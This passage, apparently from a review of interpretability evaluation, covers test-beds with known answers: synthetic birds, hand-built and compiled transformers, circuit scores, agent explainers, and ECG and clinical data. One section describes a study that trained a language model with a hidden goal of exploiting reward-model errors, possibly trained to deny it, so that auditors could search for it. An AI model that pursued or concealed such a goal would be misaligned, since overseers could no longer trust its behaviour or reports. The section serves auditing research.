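To check whether their network looked at the target object, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with only questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. The scores of the best methods barely changed. But this check is circular, because it uses the attribution methods to validate the reference answer that is supposed to test them. A more convincing check would have been to change the colour of the target and of the other objects in turn and see which changes altered the network's answer. Arras and colleagues also acknowledge that the network might use an object's shadow to work out its shape, although the reference answer leaves out shadows.

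### Taking the answer from the trained network

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, by Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), deals with this gap by intervening on the trained network. It builds on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds made from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The researcher removes one part at a time and records the change in the network's output:

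importance of a part = output for the whole bird − output without the part

If the network does not use the wings, their importance is zero, whatever the designer intended. The training data include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is within the training distribution. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into silhouettes, then converted each outline into a time series by recording the distance from the bird's centre to each point along its edge. They also made a tabular dataset with three features and tested nine methods across the three kinds of data.

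No method did well everywhere. On an overlap score where 1 is a perfect match, the methods tested on silhouettes all scored between 0.29 and 0.38. LIME had the lowest overlap but did best, at 0.93, on a second score that measures how well a map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. It separated the bird from the background without identifying which parts of the bird mattered. On time series, the best overlap was 0.52, from RISE, which hides random parts of the input and averages the effects. A version of SHAP that treated each moment as a separate feature scored 0.007.

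On the table data, the gradient scored 0.98, but the test nearly guaranteed this result. Features ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a feature's true importance was defined as the change in output when it fell by one step. For such a small step, the change is roughly the gradient multiplied by 0.01. Integrated Gradients, which measures a different quantity, scored 0.64. A test can therefore be unfair even when its answers come from the network, because the researcher still chooses the intervention. Removing one part at a time also underrates parts that duplicate each other, as in the deletion test.

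Synthetic data are simpler than real data, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues present their test as a complement to evaluation in real applications. The usual defence of synthetic tests is that a method that fails on a clean picture is unlikely to be reliable on a cluttered one. This is a reason to distrust methods that fail, but it doesn't show that methods that pass will work elsewhere. If a method highlights the planted region, it can find a region that a network of that kind probably uses. If it misses the region, either the method is wrong or the network learned to use something else, and researchers need to intervene on the network to find out which.

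### Setting the weights by hand

The gap disappears if nobody trains the network. Zhang and colleagues built an image classifier by choosing every weight themselves. It identifies the commonest of several colours in a picture by detecting each colour and counting its pixels. The building block is the ReLU, a standard operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For whole numbers, this function gives 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise:

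G(x, i) = ReLU[ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)]

To detect the number 5, the network computes G(x, 4) − G(x, 5). The result is 1 − 0 = 1 if x is 5, 1 − 1 = 0 if x is 7, and 0 − 0 = 0 if x is 3. Three such detectors, one each for a pixel's red, green and blue values, identify a colour. The full network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights. By design, every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally.

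DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the right patches in this network. But it gave positive scores to some pixels and negative scores to nearby pixels of similar colour. The researchers knew the network's whole computation, so they could rule out that it treated those pixels differently.

Attribution methods are usually claimed to work on any network of a certain class. As Zhang and colleagues point out, testing a method on one network in that class can refute the claim but can't establish it. If the method fails, its defenders can only argue that the hand-built network doesn't belong to the class, because no training procedure would produce such weights. Zhang and colleagues try to weaken this defence by using the same kinds of layer as ordinary image classifiers.

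### Compiling a program into a transformer

Colour counting is a simple task, and setting weights by hand for each new task is slow. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters. Its attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, and its MLP layers process the information at each position separately. Tracr takes a program in RASP, a small language whose instructions match these operations, and translates it into weights.

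Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, use the example of a program that reports what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It needs three instructions:

1. At each position, write 1 if the token is x and 0 otherwise.
2. From each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the numbers from instruction 1 over the selected positions.

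The MLP layer in the first layer of the transformer carries out instruction 1. One attention head in the second layer carries out instructions 2 and 3, because a head that attends equally to several positions computes their average. These two components and the connection between them are the circuit. For the sequence c, x, a, x, they produce the following values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
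| Token | c | x | a | x |
| First-layer MLP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second-layer attention head | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A researcher can use the circuit to predict the results of interventions. Changing the MLP's value at position 2 from 1 to 0 should change the outputs to 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. Switching off a component outside the circuit should change nothing. The example can also expose a wrong explanation. If the attention head counted the letter x, for instance, the outputs would be 0, 1, 1 and 2.

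Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a method might succeed on them by exploiting their unusual tidiness, or fail because it was designed for messier weights. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues built on top of Tracr, tries to address this by training a new transformer to match the compiled one internally as well as in its output. During training, its designers patch activations between inputs and check that the output changes as the program requires. They also penalise the network if components outside the intended circuit affect the output. According to Khan and colleagues, the resulting weights and activations are close to those of ordinary transformers.

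### Language models as circuit explainers

Most tests built on these networks measure whether a method can locate a circuit. Khan and colleagues instead give the circuit's location and test whether a method can explain what its parts do. They used 84 InterpBench networks, which perform small tasks such as counting, sorting and matching, and gave each of the 163 components in their circuits a short written description and one of five role labels. In the example above, the MLP is an "indicator" and the attention head is an "aggregator". They left out two tasks based on a well-known published circuit because a language model might have memorised the answer.

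The explainer is an agent, meaning a language model that can write and run code over many steps. For each component, it follows a loop:

1. Inspect the component's activations or attention patterns.
2. Propose what the component does.
3. Design and run an intervention that could prove the proposal wrong.
4. If the evidence contradicts the proposal, return to step 2 with that result in mind.

At the end, the agent chooses a role label for each component and describes the task of the whole network. Two language models judged the written descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower score. Human judges checked 17 of the components and largely agreed with these scores.

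| Language model | Correct role labels | Quality of component descriptions | Correct task descriptions | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role-label scores overstate the agents' ability. "Mapper" is correct for 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always gave this answer would score 44% without examining any component. Qwen identified two-thirds of the roles but described only a quarter of the tasks correctly. Each label score also has a standard error above three percentage points, so the scores cannot reliably rank the top three models. The written descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models scored below 0.6 out of 1.

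The three stronger models usually based their first proposals on what they had observed. They went wrong more often when testing those proposals, because they planned incompletely, wrote faulty code or left questions unresolved. A researcher who looked only at the final descriptions could not have told these causes apart.

The circuits are small, averaging two components each, and the agents didn't have to find them. A good score therefore shows that an agent can explain a simple mechanism once somebody has pointed to it. Khan and colleagues also tried an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model. The agent using Claude explained 8 of its 10 components correctly, but the reference answer came from earlier research on the circuit and wasn't built in.

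### When the score prefers the wrong circuit

Researchers can also use known circuits to test the scores they apply to unknown ones. The usual score, faithfulness, measures how closely the network's output matches the original after researchers replace the signals from every component outside the circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this score picks the better of two circuits of equal size. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks for which earlier researchers had identified circuits in ordinary language models.

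Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits by removing some components from each reference circuit and adding the same number from outside it. They then gave every circuit two scores. The faithfulness score compared the circuit's probabilities for the possible answers with those of the full network, on one set of 100 prompts. The behaviour score was how often the circuit gave the same final answer as the full network, on another 100 prompts. They counted a misranking when the circuit with the better faithfulness score had the lower behaviour score.

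The share of pairs of alternative circuits that were misranked depended heavily on what replaced the missing signals. With signals from runs on other prompts, it was between 0.7% and 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks and between 4.4% and 7.8% on the ordinary models. Using zeros instead raised it from 4.4% to 53.4% on one ordinary model's task and to 70.1% on one InterpBench task. In the misranked pairs on that InterpBench task, the higher-ranked circuit matched the network's answers 55 percentage points less often, on average, than the lower-ranked one.

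The same problem arose with circuits found by automatic search. When four search methods were applied to the ordinary models, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, even with replacements from other prompts. The average loss was small here, at one or two percentage points.

We should expect the two scores to disagree sometimes. Suppose the full network gives answer A a probability of 0.52 and answer B a probability of 0.48. A circuit that gives 0.49 and 0.51 closely matches the network's probabilities but chooses B. A circuit that gives 0.95 and 0.05 chooses A but is much more confident than the network. The second circuit gets the better behaviour score, though a researcher could reasonably prefer the first. The behaviour score also depends on replacement signals from other prompts, so it is not a neutral standard.

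Geng and colleagues offer a further explanation, which they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network. Replacing those signals puts the components in unfamiliar conditions, and the score may favour the circuit that performs best in those conditions. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the wrong preference, and the reversal held on new prompts. In 60 of those 96, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

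This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the errors. It is weaker evidence about how often they are the main cause, because the researchers tried up to 50 restorations for each pair. Checking on new prompts rules out luck with particular prompts, but some rankings may flip under many kinds of change, including changes that don't bring the network closer to its normal state.

On one InterpBench task, the built-in circuit matched the network's answers 97.8% of the time, while circuits of the same size from each of the four search methods averaged between 98.5% and 100%. A researcher choosing the circuit that best matched the network's answers would therefore have rejected the built-in one. The network may have learned to do some of the work outside that circuit, or the other circuits may hold up better when the rest of the network is disturbed. In either case, matching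 the output doesn't show that a method has found the mechanism, so tests on InterpBench should also report how many of the built-in components the method finds.

Misranking was also about twice as common among circuits found in the ordinary models (18.0%) as among those found in InterpBench networks (8.7%), with replacements from other prompts. The tasks and models differ in many ways, so the comparison is not clean, but it gives no reason to expect that a score that works on InterpBench will work as well elsewhere. A method that finds the built-in circuit is worth testing on ordinary networks. If it misses the circuit, it has failed on a small problem with a known solution, unless it has found another route that the network also uses.

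### A hidden goal for auditors to find

Compiled programs are tiny compared with what large language models do. Marks and colleagues built their hidden goal into a much larger model, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They worked in four steps:

1. They trained a language model on documents describing errors in reward models, which are the models that score a language model's answers during training.
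2. They trained it to exploit some of those errors.
3. They checked whether it also exploited errors that it had only read about. It did, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.
4. They asked four teams, who knew nothing about the training, to find out what was wrong with the model.

The third step, like the intervention that the synthetic image tests needed, checks that the model learned what the designers meant to teach. It doesn't show how the model represents the goal, so the reference answer identifies the model's goal but not the components that produce the behaviour. A claim that a method has found "the goal feature" inside the model would need separate evidence, obtained through interventions.

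Three of the four teams identified the goal. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches through the training data. The fourth team had no access to the model's weights or its training data. This shows that access helps, but not how much any single technique contributed, because the successful teams had several at once. To measure the contribution of sparse autoencoders, a researcher would have to withhold the suspicious training documents that made text search so effective, and compare teams with and without the autoencoder.

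The experiment also involved only one model. Later collections such as AuditBench (2026) plant different behaviours in a range of models, so a technique is less likely to succeed just because it happens to suit one of them. A fair test should also include some models with no planted goal. If auditors know that every model has one, they will keep looking until they find it, and the test can't measure how often they would report a hidden goal in a model without one.

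Accidental goals may be harder to find than planted ones, so designers can make the planted goal less obvious by training the model to deny having it, mixing the relevant examples into other data, or using demonstrations of the behaviour instead of documents that describe it. These measures make the test harder, but without an accidental goal for comparison, nobody can confirm that they make it more realistic.

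An audit that finds a planted goal shows that these auditors, with these tools, could find a goal of this kind. It gives limited assurance about a commercial model in which the same audit finds nothing. A failed audit can be more informative, because if auditors with full access to a model miss a planted goal, their failure to find a hidden goal in another model is weak evidence that none exists.

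## Why are heart recordings and other clinical data used as test-beds?

Planted answers require artificial data or artificial training. Clinical data are a compromise because they come from real patients, and doctors already know what many of the patterns mean. Researchers often choose heart recordings, partly because they make good tests and partly because they are easy to get and work with.

### What an ECG records

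An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from the surface of the body. A standard recording has 12 leads, which show the same activity from 12 directions. Each normal heartbeat leaves three main marks on the trace:

- The P wave is a small bump that appears when the atria, the heart's upper chambers, activate.
- The QRS complex is a sharp spike that appears when the ventricles, the lower chambers, activate.
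- The T wave is a smoother bump that appears as the ventricles recover.

Doctors can read some diagnoses directly from these marks. In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of contracting together, so the P waves vanish and the beats come at irregular intervals. A premature ventricular complex is an extra, early beat that starts in the ventricles, and its QRS complex is usually wider than those around it.

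### Features with names and measurements

ECGs suit scientific tests mainly because their features have names, units and often a known biological cause, which allows precise claims about a network. To test whether a network relies on the width of the QRS complex, for example, a researcher can widen the complex, leave the rest of the signal alone and see whether the output changes. It is much harder to test whether a network relies on "the dog's face" in a photograph.

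Software can also measure these features, so nobody has to label them by hand. Attia, Lerman and Friedman (2021), in *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features*, used a system that works in four steps:

1. Find every QRS complex in the recording and cut out a window around it.
2. Line up the windows and combine them into one representative beat.
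3. Find where each wave starts and ends.
4. Measure heights, widths, areas and slopes.

This produced 245 measurements for each of 100,000 ECGs from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. However, combining the beats hides events that happen only once, so a single extra beat may leave little trace in the measurements. Many of the measurements also rise and fall together, so the number 245 overstates how much they cover. 14 combinations of them captured 90% of the variation.

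Attia and colleagues used the measurements to find out how much of a network's behaviour the doctors' vocabulary can account for. They took two networks, one that estimated a patient's age from an ECG and one that predicted sex. For each network, they trained a "student" model to predict the network's output from the 245 measurements alone. They scored the student with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

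Here y is the network's output for a recording, ŷ is the student's prediction of it, and ȳ is the network's average output. Suppose the network estimates three patients' ages as 40, 60 and 80, and the student predicts 46, 60 and 74. R² is then 1 − 72/800 = 0.91. The patients' true ages aren't in the formula, so a good student must also reproduce the network's mistakes.

A linear student had an R² of 0.57 for age and 0.49 for sex. With a small neural network as the student, R² rose to 0.70 and 0.69. The named features account for much of the networks' behaviour but leave about 30% of the variation unexplained. Attia and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the networks found patterns that doctors have no name for, the named features are defined too imprecisely, or the networks learned false associations from the training data. R² cannot distinguish between these reasons, even though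 the first would be a medical discovery and the last would be a shortcut.

Even a perfect score would show only that the measurements contain enough information to imitate the network, since the network might use something else that varies with them. In the same study, Attia and colleagues could also recover a patient's heart rate from the age network's internal features with an R² of 0.84, although heart rate had almost no relation to age in their data. They take this as a sign that the network learned features natural to ECGs, but the probe might also have found information that the network carries and never uses. To find out, a researcher would have to change the heart-rate information inside the network and see whether its age estimates changed.

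### Public data and small networks

Large public datasets let other people repeat a test on the same recordings. *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters* (Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2025) tests a new method on PTB-XL, which holds 21,799 ten-second recordings from 18,869 patients. Their labels come from a list of 71 statements about diagnosis, rhythm and the shape of the waves. MIMIC-IV-ECG has about 800,000 recordings from a hospital in Boston, and researchers can link them to the patients' other hospital records. By contrast, anyone who wants to repeat the work of Attia and colleagues on the original data must apply to the Mayo Clinic's legal department.

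The drawback is that many results depend on the same few collections. All of PTB-XL's recordings come from one manufacturer's devices and date from 1989 to 1996. If a network learns some quirk of those devices, every method tested on that network must explain the same quirk, and the results may not carry over to another hospital's equipment.

ECGs are also small, which is mostly a convenience. A ten-second recording from 12 leads at 100 samples per second contains 12,000 numbers, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, contains about 150,000. Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, attribute much of the machine-learning community's interest in ECGs to their "apparent simplicity and reduced dimensionality". Sereda and Osipov (2021), in *How saccadic vision might help with the interpretability of deep networks*,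 chose ECGs partly for their low dimensionality, though they add that an ECG is still a scene of different objects, with waves in place of people and trees. Their experiment used heartbeats from seven healthy patients, which is enough to try out an idea but not to show that it works on patients in general.

One scientific advantage of small networks is that researchers can easily train several of them. Strodthoff and colleagues trained ten copies of one network from different random starting weights to measure how uncertain its predictions were. Researchers could do the same to check whether an interpretability method's results hold for more than one network.

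### The demand for explanations

Researchers also choose medicine because doctors and regulators ask for explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular healthcare staff, calls the lack of explanations one of the main barriers to using AI in clinics. The European Union's data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of such algorithms, although *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* notes that lawyers still debate what this means.

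This demand is a good reason to fund the work and makes a successful method more likely to reach a hospital, but it doesn't make ECGs a better test-bed for checking whether an explanation is true. The demand is also less uniform than you might think from reading grant applications. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no trend towards one.

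Researchers who use ECGs rarely check whether their explanations meet clinicians' needs. According to *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), most evaluations rely on technical scores or on looking at the maps, and few include structured judgements by clinicians. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) does report interviews with practitioners, but with only three. Its findings suggest that a simple mark showing what matters is enough for everyday practice, while detailed scores are more useful for research. A test-bed for clinicians therefore has to specify which of these uses it covers.

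### Two classes that anyone can check

Convenience can also influence which results appear in a paper. Strodthoff and colleagues trained networks on PTB-XL, mainly to compare their accuracy, and included a short section on interpretability. It shows saliency maps from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for two recordings, one with a premature ventricular complex and one from a patient with a pacemaker. The maps highlighted the extra beat in the first and the pacemaker's spikes in the second. The researchers say they chose these two classes mainly because people who aren't cardiologists can verify them.

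This is a reasonable way to illustrate a method, but the two classes are among the easiest in PTB-XL. Both have a conspicuous sign at a definite place in the signal. A filter that marked steep or unusual stretches of the trace, without using the network, might highlight much the same places. Strodthoff and colleagues present the maps without such a baseline, so the maps give little evidence that the method describes the network. They call the two maps representative but say that a statistical study of many maps is still to be done.

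The same paper describes a class that would have been much harder to illustrate, "non-specific intraventricular conduction disturbance", which covers several kinds of slowed conduction in the ventricles. The network's AUC for this class was 0.74, meaning that it gave a recording with the disturbance a higher score than one without it 74% of the time (0.5 would be guessing). When Strodthoff and colleagues divided the recordings into two groups by the network's outputs, the AUC was 0.91 in one group but only 0.59 in the other, where most of the recordings were also labelled "normal". A saliency map for a recording in the second group would be hard to judge because the label doesn't specify a single pattern to look for. Choosing the classes at random, or showing the hardest ones alongside the easiest, would give readers a fairer picture of the method.

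### When the expert's answer fails

As with the hospital marker on the X-rays, a network may rely on signs other than the ones doctors use. Suppose a network detects atrial fibrillation purely from the irregular spacing of the beats. A faithful map would highlight the QRS complexes, which show the spacing, while a reference answer based on the missing P waves would mark the stretches just before those complexes. The deletion test is also hard to apply here, because a researcher cannot delete a wave that is already absent. Researchers would learn more by adding artificial P waves to the recording in one experiment, evening out the spacing in another, and seeing which change stops the network from detecting atrial fibrillation.

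For some tasks, experts don't know which parts of the signal matter. The networks that Strodthoff and colleagues trained estimated a patient's age with an average error of about seven years and identified sex correctly in about 84% of cases. Cardiologists don't read age or sex from an ECG, so nobody can outline the part of the trace that shows a patient is 63. Boubekki and colleagues therefore check their method on heart abnormalities, whose signs are known, and use age prediction to look for new patterns. This is sensible, but success on the first task doesn't guarantee that a pattern found on the second is real. Any such pattern needs its own test, such as changing it in the signal and measuring the effect on the predicted age.

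Labels can be wrong too. Strodthoff and colleagues point out that PTB-XL's labels come from cardiologists reading the ECG itself, with no independent confirmation of the patient's condition. Boubekki and colleagues describe a clinical review of three recordings on which the network and the label disagreed:

| Label in PTB-XL | Network's prediction | Finding of the clinical review |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Changes in the ST segment and T wave | Signs of an earlier heart attack, so the label was wrong |
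| Normal | Heart attack, with 99.9% confidence | Abnormal waves, possibly from a current lack of blood flow, so the label was wrong |
| Conduction disturbance | Normal | Three extra beats in an otherwise normal recording, so neither answer was clearly wrong |

Three chosen examples of mislabelled heart recordings can't show how common such errors are, but they show how an error could spoil a test. If a recording with signs of a heart attack were labelled "normal" and researchers used that label as the reference answer, they would mark down a map that correctly highlighted those signs. In *UniCoMTE* (2025), experts rated altered ECGs meant to show what would change a network's prediction. They found the explanations helpful overall. When they found one unhelpful, it was often because the label differed from their own reading or because clinicians used different diagnostic criteria. In those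 cases, a low rating may reflect a disagreement about the diagnosis rather than a fault in the method.

Finally, recordings from one patient resemble each other. In PTB-XL, 2,930 recordings (13%) come from a patient who already has another recording in the collection. The same is true of 32% of recordings in CODE-15%, a Brazilian collection of 345,779 recordings from 233,770 patients. If one patient's recordings appear in both the training and test data, a network can score well by recognising the patient. PTB-XL's recommended split avoids this by keeping each patient's recordings together.

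Repeats also make results look more certain than they are. If each patient contributes m recordings, and the results for two recordings from the same patient have a correlation of r, then n recordings are worth only this many independent ones:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Suppose a researcher tests a method on 1,000 recordings, ten from each of 100 patients, and r is 0.5. The effective number of recordings is 1,000/5.5, or about 182. If the method gives the right answer 70% of the time, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 independent recordings. The 12 leads within a recording are not independent either, because they show the same heartbeats, so a map that highlights the right moment in all of them does not count as 12 separate successes.

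### Intensive-care and brain recordings

Intensive-care records contain vital signs, laboratory results and treatments over a patient's stay. They are easier to explain than ECGs in one respect. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) notes that single values in health records have a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that a model relied on a patient's glucose level can judge whether that makes sense.

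A typical task with hospital records is to predict whether the patient will die in hospital, but doctors have no guideline for which reading at which hour should determine the answer. A patient with dangerously low blood pressure may survive because the staff acted quickly, so a network could learn to treat some alarming readings as less serious than a doctor would. The records also reflect what staff chose to measure, so a network might respond to an unusual blood test having been ordered, whatever the result. Doctors can say which readings worry them, but this is a weaker reference answer than a named wave at a known place in a heart recording.

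An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The quality of the reference answer depends on the task. Rules for scoring sleep name certain short patterns, such as bursts of activity called spindles, and a researcher can check whether a map highlights them. For seizures, experts usually mark the start and end, but these marks give little information about which features of the signal a network should use. Blinks and muscle movements also show up in the recording, and a network can use them as shortcuts. Experts may disagree about where an event begins or whether it occurred at all. *To explain or not to explain?* points out that, in clinical AI generally, an answer that all clinicians accept may not exist. Researchers could have several experts mark each recording and report how much the experts agree, so that readers know how high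 a method could reasonably score.

### Can an explanation justify one decision?

Some researchers doubt that current interpretability methods can do what clinicians most want from them. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health* that explanations can help developers examine a system as a whole but should not be used to justify a decision about a single patient. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) sets out the reasoning. A heat map shows which part of a lung scan affected the model's output, but not which features of that part did. The doctor has to guess, and will probably assume that the model used whatever features the doctor finds important. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough testing across many different populations and evidence that patients do better, which is how medicine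 already accepts drugs whose mechanisms are unknown.

Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection mostly applies to images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own, whereas a single value in a health record has meaning. ECGs fall in between. A single voltage sample is as meaningless as a pixel, and a map that highlights the QRS complex doesn't show whether its height, width or timing mattered. An explanation in named measurements would make this clearer, if the network really uses those measurements.

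Holm argues that patients need explanations to take part in decisions about their treatment. If an AI system recommends a double mastectomy to a woman with cancer, her doctor can tell her that the system is usually accurate, but she also needs to know why it prefers this option. This is a strong argument for wanting explanations, but it doesn't show that the available ones are true. On that point, Holm says only that better methods may still arrive, which is compatible with current ones falling short.

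Later evidence is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* quotes an author of a chest X-ray study who considers saliency maps too unreliable to validate individual decisions.

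*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a more encouraging result. The average accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The gain was statistically significant, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

These results measure how useful explanations are to doctors, not how faithful they are to the model. Researchers could test whether the benefit depends on faithfulness by giving some doctors equally plausible explanations unrelated to the model. If those doctors improve just as much, faithfulness doesn't explain the benefit.

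## What have tests on medical signals found?

Researchers have also tested, mostly on ECGs, whether explanations match the network. The older tests compare attribution methods, and several of the newer ones use sparse autoencoders.

### Twelve attribution methods on heartbeats

In *Signal or noise?* (2026), van der Harst and van Es tested 12 attribution methods on networks that sort ECGs into nine diagnostic classes. Their dataset contained 873,710 median beats, each a single beat that represents a whole recording. Every network had an AUC above 0.95, so poor classification can't be the reason for poor attribution maps.

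Maps from different methods correlated weakly, and the agreement varied widely. When the researchers compared maps from a single method across networks trained from different random starting weights, the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods. Scrambling a network's weights soon made the maps unlike the originals, but for some methods the correlation never fell to zero. Tests that altered the input showed that the methods also differed in how well they found the features that mattered to the network's performance.

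Because the methods agree only weakly, a doctor's understanding of a network depends on which method is used. The weak agreement doesn't show which methods are wrong, because they measure different quantities. The correlations of 0.41 to 0.65 are also hard to interpret, because the networks may have learned different features, in which case faithful maps should differ. A researcher could check this by running the deletion test on two of the networks, using both networks' maps on each. If each network's own map predicts its behaviour better than the other map does, at least part of the difference between the maps reflects a difference between the networks.

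The correlation that remains after the weights are scrambled is harder to justify. It may come from the ECG itself. The QRS complex is the tallest part of most beats, so a method that multiplies the gradient by the signal will tend to highlight it whatever the weights are.

A median beat contains no information about the spacing between beats, so the study's results may not apply to networks that diagnose rhythm problems from full recordings. Van der Harst and van Es advise using attribution methods cautiously and checking them on each task. They suggest that ECGs altered to change the prediction, or models that are interpretable by design, may serve doctors better.

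### Earlier tests with different winners

Researchers had already spent several years looking for the best attribution method for ECGs. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that most attribution methods, and most tests of them, came from work on photographs. The paper argued that researchers have to verify a method again on ECG data and tasks, because its performance depends on what it is used for.

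They tested eleven methods on Icentia11K, a collection of single-lead recordings from 11,000 patients in which every beat has a label. Their network classified eight-second stretches as normal, as containing an early beat from the atria, or as containing an early beat from the ventricles. The labels show where the early beats are, which gives a reference answer. They used three scores:

- The overlap score takes the n highest-scoring moments, where n is the number of moments in the early beats, and compares them with those beats. If the two sets share m moments, the score is m / (2n − m).
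- The pointing score is how often the single highest-scoring moment falls in an early beat.
- The deletion score is the gap between the curves for deleting the least relevant and the most relevant parts first.

| Method | Overlap | Pointing | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 0.705 | 0.888 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.224 | 0.684 | 0.885 |
| Gradient | 0.190 | 0.365 | 0.346 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.138 | 0.225 | 0.384 |
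| KernelSHAP | 0.116 | 0.398 | 0.237 |
| Random | 0.109 | 0.186 | 0.004 |

Suh and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM is the right method for ECGs, but it has a large lead only on the overlap score. On the other two scores, Integrated Gradients almost matches it. Grad-CAM's overlap of 0.485 means that roughly 65% of the moments it selected lay in the early beats, compared with 37% for Integrated Gradients. A method scores higher on overlap if it fills in the whole beat, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse maps. If the network recognised an early beat from its QRS complex, a faithful map would cover only a small part of the beat and score badly.

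There are two other reasons for caution. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient have identical scores to four decimal places on all three measures, so the software may have computed the same map for both. The comparison also included only recordings that the network classified correctly with over 90% confidence. This prevents a poor network from distorting the results, but it leaves out the network's mistakes, which people often want explained.

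Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, set a much smaller target. They trained networks to measure the height of one wave in each of the 12 leads. When a network measures the P wave in lead V1, the map should highlight that wave in that lead. They compared four methods in six experiments, one for each combination of three waves and two types of network.

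According to the paper, only the plain gradient gave its highest scores to the right wave in all six experiments. Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation favoured the R peak, the tall spike in the QRS complex, even when the network was measuring the P wave or the T wave. (According to a caption in the same paper, however, all four methods favoured the QRS complex.) The best method in the earlier test therefore failed in this one, while the plain gradient, one of the weaker methods in that test, came first.

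The failure isn't conclusive. As Wagner and colleagues acknowledge, a network might use the R peak to locate the P wave before measuring it, and a faithful map would then highlight both. Moving the R peak while keeping the P wave fixed would show whether the measurement depends on the R peak.

The choice of lead causes a similar problem. Four of the six limb leads can be calculated from the other two. Lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I. A network can therefore measure a wave in lead III from leads I and II, and a faithful map would then highlight those two leads even though the reference answer is lead III. Consistent with this, the maps were less specific in the limb leads than in the chest leads.

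### Testing for a named feature

To find out which property of a wave matters, and not just where the network is looking, Wagner and colleagues used a method called TCAV, which works in three steps:

1. Collect ECGs that have a property, such as a wide QRS complex, and others chosen at random that lack it.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups using the activations in one layer. The classifier gives a direction in the activations that stands for the property.
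3. Check whether moving the activations in that direction raises the network's output for a diagnosis.

They repeated this with ten directions in each of ten trained networks. They accepted a result only if the classifier was more than 70% accurate and the scores varied little and clearly favoured one direction of effect. Both types of network used QRS width to recognise complete left bundle branch block, a conduction fault in which the QRS complex lasts at least 120 milliseconds. However, the test can fail to distinguish QRS width from other properties that usually accompany a wide QRS complex, because their directions in the network will be similar.

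Wagner and colleagues also averaged gradient maps over the 100 strongest predictions for each diagnosis. For an old heart attack in the lower wall of the heart, the maps highlighted the Q wave, the first downward part of the QRS complex, in leads II, III and aVF, where cardiologists look for it. These averages are better evidence than a few chosen recordings, but the strongest predictions probably come from patients with the clearest textbook signs.

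### Does a synthetic test predict the ECG result?

*InterpretTime* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022) relied on the deletion test, which doesn't require knowing which parts of the input the network should use. It compared six methods on three synthetic datasets and one ECG dataset, using three types of network. On the ECGs, Shapley Value Sampling came first every time and Integrated Gradients came second.

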